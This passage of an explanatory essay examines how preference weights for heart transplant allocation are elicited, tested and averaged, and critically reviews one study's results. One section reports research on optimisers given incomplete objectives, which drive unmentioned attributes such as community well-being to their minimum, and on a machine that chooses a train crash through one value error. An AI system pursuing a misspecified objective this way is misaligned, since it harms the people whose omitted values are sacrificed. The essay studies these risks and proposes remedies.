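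In the heart study, linear weights predicted participants' answers to random questions at least as well as language models did. This check is weaker if those questions also used profiles of length 1. A better test is to take two profiles that a person finds about equally good and ask her to compare their average with either one. If her utility is linear, she should find the average about equally good.

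### What an optimiser does with a linear objective

A linear objective trades one attribute for another at a constant rate. With the cardiologist's weights, one extra life-year per heart offsets a 14-percentage-point fall in the transplant rate of disadvantaged patients. An optimiser would therefore cut that rate from 60% to 20% in return for three more life-years per heart. The cardiologist may well have meant the exchange rate to apply only to small changes around 60%, but the formula applies it to changes of any size.

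Linear objectives also favour extremes. If a designer can mix two policies, a linear utility never ranks the mixture above both of them. Some reasonable compromises can't rank first under any weights. For example, if the options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the compromise always scores 0.45. One of the other two always scores at least 0.5, because its score is the larger weight.

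The most dangerous mistake is to omit attributes that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could improve its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

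Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, but it then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The designer ends up worse off than at the start and would have done better to stop when the total was 20.

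A second theorem gives the exact condition under which any incomplete objective can do unlimited harm. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without overall utility eventually dropping below that level. The harm is then unlimited if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. In organ allocation it can't, because no group's transplant rate can go below zero, but a group whose rate reaches zero is still seriously harmed. The model also assumes that the machine can always raise a mentioned attribute by lowering an unmentioned one. In practice, some omitted attributes probably improve along with the included ones, as a recipient's quality of life may improve with life-years gained.

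*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites Neth's criticism that the earlier model covers only missing attributes, and gives a condition under which an objective that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic. In a simpler model with no attributes, a single error can be enough. A machine controls two railway switches, and its values match people's for three of the four settings. It wrongly gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so it chooses that setting.

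Linear utilities offer some protection here, because an error in the weights can't be concentrated on one outcome. This protection disappears if the person's true utility isn't linear or if an attribute is missing.

### Floors, new questions and new attributes

Designers can limit the damage with floors, such as a rule that at least 50% of disadvantaged patients must receive a transplant. Floors also suit people who refuse to trade away some attribute for any gain in the others, and so violate the Archimedean condition. But somebody has to choose the number, and the optimiser will often push the rate down to it. A 50% floor also lets the optimiser trade a drop from 51% to 50% for other gains but rules out 49% whatever the gains, and few people would endorse such a sharp cutoff.

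Another remedy is to ask new questions near the chosen policy. Any smooth utility is nearly linear over small changes, so weights learned from realistic, similar profiles should be accurate there. At (0.9, 0.1), small changes in access are worth three times as much to the hospital director as small changes in life-years. New questions would therefore give weights of about 0.25 for life-years and 0.75 for access, and the optimiser would move back towards balance. The designer also has to limit the size of each step, because otherwise the optimiser would go past the middle to (0, 1). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise show that a person who regularly updates an incomplete objective can benefit from the machine, at least in theory.

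This remedy takes more of people's time and partly defeats the aim of learning reusable weights. An alternative is to optimise less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of options rather than taking the best one.

Designers can also add attributes, including ones computed from existing ones. For the hospital director, they could add the lower of her two scores. With equal weights on all three numbers, (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 and each corner scores 0.33, as she would want. The utility is still linear in its weights, so each answer still gives a cut. But the program can no longer vary every number freely, because the third depends on the other two. Someone also has to think of the right attribute first.

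### Richer models and their price

A piecewise-linear utility approximates a curve with several straight segments. Wei and colleagues extend their method of perpendicular cuts to such utilities for a single attribute under risk. Suppose they divide the range for life-years, 5 to 22, into four equal intervals. The unknowns are the increases in utility over the intervals, a₁ to a₄, which sum to 1. A person then chooses between 13.5 life-years for certain and a coin toss between 5 and 22. The certain option has utility a₁ + a₂ and the coin toss has expected utility 0.5, so her answer again gives a linear cut.

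Wei and colleagues prove that each round of questions shrinks the area between the estimated curve and the true one by at least a fixed factor. For smooth curves, they add breakpoints as they go. The error then comes from the gap between the curve and its straight segments, and from the remaining uncertainty about the increments. The gambles use only outcomes at the current breakpoints, where the approximation can match the true curve exactly.

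The drawback is that people don't judge gambles consistently. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that the measured utility is more strongly curved when the questions use higher probabilities.

Generalised additive models allow interactions, but only within small groups of attributes. A designer could put the transplant rate and waitlist survival in one group and keep the other four attributes separate. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a program that asks about one group at a time, which keeps the questions short. Comparisons again give linear constraints. *UCP-Networks* (2013) takes a related approach, using a directed graph to show which attributes' values depend on which others.

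Richer models need more questions because they have more weights. The table applies the earlier binary search calculation to several models with six attributes, again with a target of 0.05.

| Model | Weights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 35 |
| Linear, plus a product of one pair of attributes | 7 | 42 |
| Two segments per attribute | 12 | 88 |
| Linear, plus a product of every pair | 21 | 180 |
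| Four segments per attribute | 24 | 207 |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that the program can vary every number in a profile independently, which it can't do with products or segments, and that no weight is negative, which is false when attributes substitute for each other. Still, adding one well-chosen interaction takes only about seven more questions, while allowing for every interaction takes far more than a volunteer would answer. So it makes sense to test for curvature and interactions first and add only the terms needed to fit people's answers.

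A designer who only wants to pick a good policy can still use regret to stop asking questions early. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* reports that choosing questions to reduce regret has required few answers in several domains.

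## What happened when the method was tried on heart transplant allocation?

Zilberstein and colleagues shared their questionnaire with members of academic communities. The target accuracy was ε = 0.05, and the program asked up to 30 cutting-plane questions before it started sieving. Of the 48 people who began, 26 finished. The researchers averaged the 26 finishers' utility weights, trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility, and tested the policy in a simulator on real cases from 2019.

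### What the participants saw

Each screen showed two possible years of heart transplantation side by side, with a row for each attribute and a column for the difference between the two years. Participants chose one of the options or "too close to call", and could type a reason.

Some of the six attributes have definitions that a participant might not guess. Life-years gained is a patient's predicted survival with a new heart minus their predicted survival without one, so someone who would live one year on the waiting list and 11 years after a transplant gains ten. "Hard to match" covers everyone with blood type O and patients whose antibodies rule out more than half of donors. The numbers on the screen show this group as half of the waiting list. A heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, which limits how far it can travel.

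Other totals on the screen were inconsistent too, besides the death counts discussed earlier. In the sample question, the totals for life-years and for miles both correspond to about 3,500 hearts a year, but the two options list 3,857 and 3,762 transplants. A participant who chose the first option for its 95 additional transplants was counting hearts that were not included in the life-year and mile totals.

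### Who finished, and after how many questions

Participants needed 39.8 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 12.7. They then answered ten more as a check, so a typical participant made about 50 comparisons. The fastest took 17 questions and finished within the cutting-plane phase. The slowest took 74 and must have sorted at least one sample of profiles, because the final search alone takes fewer than 20 questions.

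An average of 40 agrees with the simulations, but it doesn't show that the weights are right, because the program stops even when some answers are mistaken.

The 22 people who gave up, 46% of those who started, did so after 8.3 questions on average. The study gives no information about their backgrounds or preferences. If some of them left because they disliked trading lives against fairness, the average weights leave out people with that view.

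Of the 26 people who finished, 14 had a doctorate, 16 were under 36, and 15 lived in the US Northeast. The published breakdown lists none as Black. The group was not a cross-section of the public, and the researchers did not set out to recruit patients or clinicians. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US heart transplant centres, but they did not survey those centres, so the similarity does not make the sample more informative.

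### Do the weights predict new answers?

The ten check questions were random pairs of profiles that the program had not used to learn the weights. The table shows how often the learned weights predicted the participant's answer.

| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

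With no tolerance, a "too close to call" answer counts as correct only if the two profiles tie exactly, which almost never happens. Leaving out the 12 answers of this kind is therefore reasonable, and 80% is probably the fairest single figure. (The averages for all answers fit 24 people with ten answers each but can't come from 26, so two participants may have skipped the check.)

Keswani and colleagues found that people comparing patients depart from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. If the same is true when people compare outcomes, even perfect weights would predict some answers wrongly, and a score of 80% may be close to the highest possible.

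The figures for larger tolerances are less impressive than they look. Zilberstein and colleagues are too generous when they write that the linear utilities "nearly perfectly agree" with people's decisions at a tolerance of 0.1. At that tolerance, either choice counts as agreement whenever the predicted gap in utility is smaller than 0.1. If half of the pairs were that close, someone who chose by tossing a coin would score 75%. For a person with the study's average weights, a gap of 0.1 is also equivalent to about 4.6 life-years per heart, more than the present policy achieves in total.

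Accuracy varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the margin of error on the 75.8% average is about seven points either way. A sample of this size is enough to show that the weights do much better than chance, but not to distinguish a method that is right 72% of the time from one that is right 79% of the time. Measuring how much of the accuracy comes from learning each person's own weights would require predicting each participant's answers from the other participants' average weights, and the researchers report no such test.

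### Can a language model do better?

If people's preferences are far from linear, a language model might predict their answers better than a weighted sum would, because it can take account of thresholds, exceptions and stated principles. Zilberstein and colleagues tested this on the 13 participants who had explained at least one answer in writing.

They tried three ways of predicting a participant's answers to the ten check questions. In the basic version, the model read the participant's earlier comparisons, answers and explanations. In the assisted version, the model also received the learned weights and their prediction, with instructions to override them if the explanations gave a reason to. The gated version used the weights alone when the predicted gap was larger than 0.1 and the assisted model otherwise. The weights alone were right 82.3% of the time.

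| Model | Basic | Assisted | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

These percentages come from 130 answers, of which the weights got 107 right and the best language model got 103. A difference of four is too small to show that either method is better. The evidence would be strongest if the weights were right on four questions that the language model got wrong, and the two were both right or both wrong on every other question. Even then, if neither method were really better, all four differences would favor the same method one time in eight.

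Without the weights, GPT-5.4 mini got 23 fewer answers right than the weights did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The weights therefore contain information that this model did not extract from the same history. But two of the three models are small, and a stronger model might extract more.

The gated method differs from the weights only on close questions, so its whole shortfall of six to ten answers comes from those questions. One would expect people's explanations to be most useful there, but the language models did worse than simple addition.

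Zilberstein and colleagues conclude that the comparison supports linear utilities as a predictive model. The comparison shows that linear utilities are a good practical choice among the methods tested, but it is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear, because a language model can fail to predict a person for many other reasons. A more direct test would fit a curved utility to the same answers and compare its predictions.

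The 13 participants who wrote explanations were also easier to predict than the rest, whose answers agreed with their weights just under 70% of the time. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that these 13 may have been more engaged and consistent. If so, the weights of roughly half the sample are considerably less reliable than one would conclude from the overall average.

### What the participants valued

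The table gives the average weights, how much they varied between participants, and the margin of error that a random sample of 26 people would have.

| Attribute | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | ±0.07 |
| Waitlist survival | 0.28 | 0.20 | ±0.08 |
| Waitlist transplant rate | 0.12 | 0.09 | ±0.04 |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | ±0.06 |
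| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | ±0.03 |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 | ±0.02 |

The average participant would give up one life-year per heart to raise waitlist survival by about four percentage points, or to raise the transplant rate of distressed communities by 15 points. The average participant would also accept about 540 more miles of travel per heart to gain one life-year.

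Life-years and survival clearly mattered more to this group than the other four attributes. Which of the two mattered more is less certain because their margins of error overlap, and the three transplant rates are too close to rank. These results apply to people similar to those who took part. A larger sample from the same universities would reduce the margins of error, but it wouldn't show what patients on the waiting list want.

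The weight for hard-to-match patients has a standard deviation well above its mean. Since no weight can be negative, most participants must have given the attribute very little weight and a few a great deal. For example, 24 people with a weight of 0.055 and two with a weight of 0.65 would produce the published figures, though none of them would have a weight close to the average of 0.10.

### Adding up 26 people's preferences

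A policy needs one objective, so the researchers took the mean of the participants' weight vectors. This has a simple interpretation. If participant i has weights wᵢ, the average utility of an outcome x for m people is

(w₁·x + w₂·x + … + w_m·x) / m = w̄·x

where w̄ is the mean weight vector. Maximising the mean utility function therefore maximises the total of everyone's utilities, which is the utilitarian rule. Accuracy carries over as well: if every individual estimate is within ε of the truth, so is the mean.

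However, adding people's utilities only makes sense if they are on a common scale, and pairwise comparisons don't measure how strongly one person feels compared with another. The scale is set by convention, through the choice of normalisation. Suppose one person cares only about life-years and another cares equally about life-years and survival. If each person's weights sum to 1, their vectors are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the mean is (0.75, 0.25), which values life-years three times as highly as survival. If the vectors are instead scaled to length 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and the ratio falls to 2.4. A rule that gains 0.27 on survival and loses 0.1 on life-years is worse than the present one under the first convention and better under the second.

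Vectors of length 1 give more influence to people who care about many things. With six attributes, the weights of someone who values all of them equally add up to about 2.45, compared with 1 for someone who values only one. The study's appendix defines the mean for vectors of length 1, while its results table gives weights that sum to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues say that either form is acceptable as long as everyone's weights use the same one, but the choice can change the group's priorities.

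The ranges of the attributes also affect the mean. A wider range changes one person's weights without changing their trade-offs, but it can change the trade-offs implied by a group's mean. If the designers doubled the range for life-years in the example above, the second person's weights would become (0.667, 0.333) and the first person's would stay at (1, 0), giving a mean of (0.833, 0.167). When this mean is converted back to the old range, the pair values life-years 2.5 times as highly as survival, down from three times, although neither person has changed their mind.

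Averaging also lets participants gain influence by exaggerating. One participant in 26 can move the mean weight of an attribute by as much as 0.038, which is almost the entire average weight on distance. A remote hospital that understood this would have a reason to overstate how much it cares about distance.

Medians are harder to manipulate, but they can contradict one another. Suppose three people value life-years at 1, 1 and 3 times survival, and survival at 1, 3 and 1 times access. They must then value life-years at 1, 3 and 3 times access. The medians give life-years the same value as survival, and survival the same value as access, but make life-years three times as valuable as access. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that later studies could adapt the rules for combining people's exchange rates developed by Conitzer and others in their work on "societal tradeoffs".

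### From weights to a policy

The mean weights describe a good year but don't say who should receive the next heart. The researchers got from one to the other in four steps:

1. They took all the donors and patients from January to March 2019 and used integer programming to find the allocation with the highest utility. This is the hindsight optimum. No real policy could match it, because it relies on knowing who will arrive later.
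2. They set up a small neural network that gives each waiting patient a number called a potential. The policy adds the potential to the patient's predicted life-years gained and chooses the patient with the highest total.
3. They trained the network until its choices resembled those of the hindsight optimum as closely as possible.
4. They ran the finished policy on the arrivals from April to December 2019, which had played no part in training the network.

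Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm introduced potentials in 2012 for kidney exchange, to take account of how useful a patient might be in later matches. In the heart study they also bring in the attributes other than life-years. Say that one patient would gain 11 years and another, who is hard to match, would gain 10.2. If their potentials are 0 and 1.5, the heart goes to the second patient. (These numbers are invented.)

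The table compares the result with the current rules, the hindsight optimum, and the largest-gain rule described earlier, called "greedy" in the study.

| | Present rules | Greedy | Learned policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waitlist survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Waitlist transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
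| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The learned policy does better than the present rules on every attribute except distance. Hearts would travel 121 miles further on average, an increase of 20%. By the participants' weights, this is only as bad as losing 0.2 life-years per heart. But the average doesn't show how many journeys would come close to the four-hour limit, which a surgeon might care about more.

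About two thirds of the remaining utility gap between the learned policy and the hindsight optimum comes from distance. Journeys are much shorter under the hindsight optimum, because someone who knows the future can wait for a suitable heart nearby.

### How much did the elicited weights add?

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on asking anyone about their values. Greedy allocation raises utility by 0.122 over the present rules and the learned policy by 0.133, so the greedy rule alone achieves 92% of the gain. Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, had already shown in simulation that the present policy is considerably worse than matching each heart to the patient who gains the most years.

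The learned policy scores 0.011 higher than the greedy rule, which is equivalent to about half a life-year per heart. The gain comes from higher transplant rates for patients from distressed communities, up 5.4 percentage points, and for patients who are hard to match, up 3.3 points. These increases are substantial for those patients and reduce total life-years very little.

But almost any reasonable weights would favour this exchange, as the cardiologist's comparison of the same two policies showed. It would be more interesting to know whether precise weights led the researchers to a better policy than rough ones would have. The paper doesn't test this, but the researchers could do so by training a second policy on equal weights and scoring it with the participants' utility function.

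Waitlist survival has the second-largest weight, but it barely affected the result because the survival rate is between 87.3% and 87.6% under all four policies. The questionnaire covered rates from 50% to 100%, so participants spent much of their effort on a trade-off that hardly arises among the simulated policies. Their answers about survival would only become useful if some future policy could change the rate.

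### A ratio without a natural zero

Zilberstein and colleagues call the share of the optimum a competitive ratio. In the theory of online algorithms, this term usually means a worst-case guarantee, but here it is an average over one simulated period. A more basic problem is that a figure such as "66% of the optimum" depends on where zero is set on the utility scales, because adding the same constant to every utility changes the ratio without changing any preferences.

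Adding 0.2 to each utility raises the present rules' score from 0.66 to 0.76. Ordinary design choices also change the score. It would be 0.73 if the designers had measured life-years from 0 rather than from 5, and 0.47 if they had measured survival from 80% rather than from 50%, a range that would still cover all the simulated policies. The published utilities seem to scale distance differently from the questionnaire. They can be reproduced only by counting distance as a loss between 0 and −1, although every attribute was supposed to run from 0 to 1. Correcting this would raise the score from 0.66 to 0.69.

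The share of the possible improvement does not have this problem, because any constant added to the utilities cancels when one is subtracted from another. The hindsight optimum has a utility 0.158 higher than the present rules. The greedy rule achieves 77% of this improvement and the learned policy 84%. The learned policy is still good on this measure, but "near-optimal" describes it less naturally.

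### Are the life-years real?

About nine tenths of the learned policy's advantage over the present rules comes from one row of the table, life-years per heart, which rises from 4.53 to 10.10. The researchers estimated these life-years rather than observing them. They used Cox models, a standard statistical method for survival times, with data on 60,055 transplants and 120,282 waiting-list periods between 1987 and 2022.

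The study apparently uses the same kind of estimate to select patients and to score the result, which can exaggerate the benefit. In an extreme case, suppose 100 patients would all gain five years, but the estimates are typically off by two years in either direction. The highest of the 100 estimates would be about ten years. A greedy rule would pick that patient each time and appear to gain ten years per heart, twice the true gain. The current rules don't use the estimates, so their score would stay at about five.

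Real patients differ greatly in how much they benefit, so much of the measured gain may be genuine, but the simulation can't show how much. The data behind the estimates also include 2019, the year of the test, which makes the test less independent than the split between training and test months suggests. Scoring every policy with a second model, fitted to different patients, would give a better idea of how large the problem is.

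Another uncertainty is how hospitals would behave, since a transplant centre can refuse a heart. Anagnostides and colleagues had earlier used their simulator to study the effect of such refusals. The only constraints on who can receive a heart mentioned in the 2026 paper are blood type and a limit of 1,000 nautical miles. If centres often turned down distant hearts, a policy that lengthens journeys would lose part of its advantage.

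### Trials in other fields

Participants in the heart study did not see the policy derived from their answers, but those in an earlier experiment on COVID-19 did. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between policies for allocating intensive care beds. They generated 25 policies and used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate what each would have achieved. For each policy, participants saw total life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

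The program assumed linear utility and chose each question to improve the worst-case utility of the policy it would eventually recommend, rather than to learn the weights accurately. Each participant answered ten of these questions and ten random ones, and half of the participants started with the random ones. Between the two sets, everyone solved three short puzzles intended to clear their memory. Each set of answers led to a recommended policy, and at the end the participant chose between the two.

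Of 193 participants, 94 preferred the recommendation based on the program's questions, 61 preferred the one based on random questions, and 38 had no preference. Johnston and colleagues call this a 21% improvement, which is the difference between 94 and 61 as a share of the 155 people who had a preference. The result is unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that well-chosen questions can lead to policies people prefer, whereas the heart study tested only whether the weights predict further answers.

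The participants were paid online workers, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare. They took 6.5 minutes on average to complete 21 comparisons and the puzzles, or less than 19 seconds per comparison, although each policy came with 14 numbers. Some probably looked at only a few rows. Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment does not show that either recommendation was the participant's favourite among the 25 policies.

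The method came from work on housing in Los Angeles, where the difference between decisions and outcomes is especially clear. Black and White people there receive housing resources at equal rates, but Black people return to homelessness twice as often. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, used historical data to generate alternative allocation policies, which officials could compare on efficiency, fairness and ease of interpretation.

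They tested their questions on simulated users, each of whom had to choose from a fixed list of options. After ten questions, the guaranteed utility of the recommended option averaged 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for random questions and 0.64 for the older polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues. This lead is expected, because the new method was designed to maximise the guarantee. The Bayesian method of Sauré and Vielma was slightly ahead on the true rank of the recommendation after ten questions. Random questions came surprisingly close to the polyhedral method, and beat it on the guarantee, despite doing so badly in the heart study's simulations. This is probably because many questions chosen to learn the weights concern differences that don't affect which of the available options is best.

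Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu applied related techniques to kidney allocation in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020). Their program recommends one of several simulated US allocation policies and tries to minimize worst-case regret. The user rates how much they like a single policy on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than comparing two. This gives more information per question, but it brings back the numerical judgements that comparisons are meant to avoid. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2020), by Yu and colleagues, applies the same approach of choosing from a fixed set to models that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

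Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they choose how to score a classifier, such as a program that detects a disease. The diagnoses are decisions, and the outcome is the table of correct and incorrect diagnoses, known as a confusion matrix. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease. One classifier finds 80 of them and raises 90 false alarms, while another finds 90 and raises 180 false alarms. A doctor who prefers the second accepts 90 more false alarms to find ten more patients, so she must consider a missed case more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

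Hiranandani and colleagues called this approach metric elicitation. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018), they proved that a small number of comparisons is enough to learn a linear measure or a ratio of two linear measures. With two possible diagnoses, a linear measure has only one unknown trade-off, which binary search can find quickly. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a preliminary study in which ten people answered such questions on a website.

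*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes checking the result with almost the same method as the heart study. After the learning phase, each participant answered 15 comparisons of random confusion matrices without being told that the phase had ended. The researchers counted how often the learned measure agreed with their answers. The participants were between 25 and 28 years old, and none claimed more than some knowledge of healthcare. They gave 150 answers in total, so the test was about as small as the heart study's comparison with language models.

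Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built a web interface and ran their own user study. They point out that earlier work on metric elicitation assumed people can most easily give their preferences by comparing statistics such as confusion matrices. The heart study makes the same assumption about yearly rates and averages, and 22 of its 48 participants left early, which is a reason to test the assumption.
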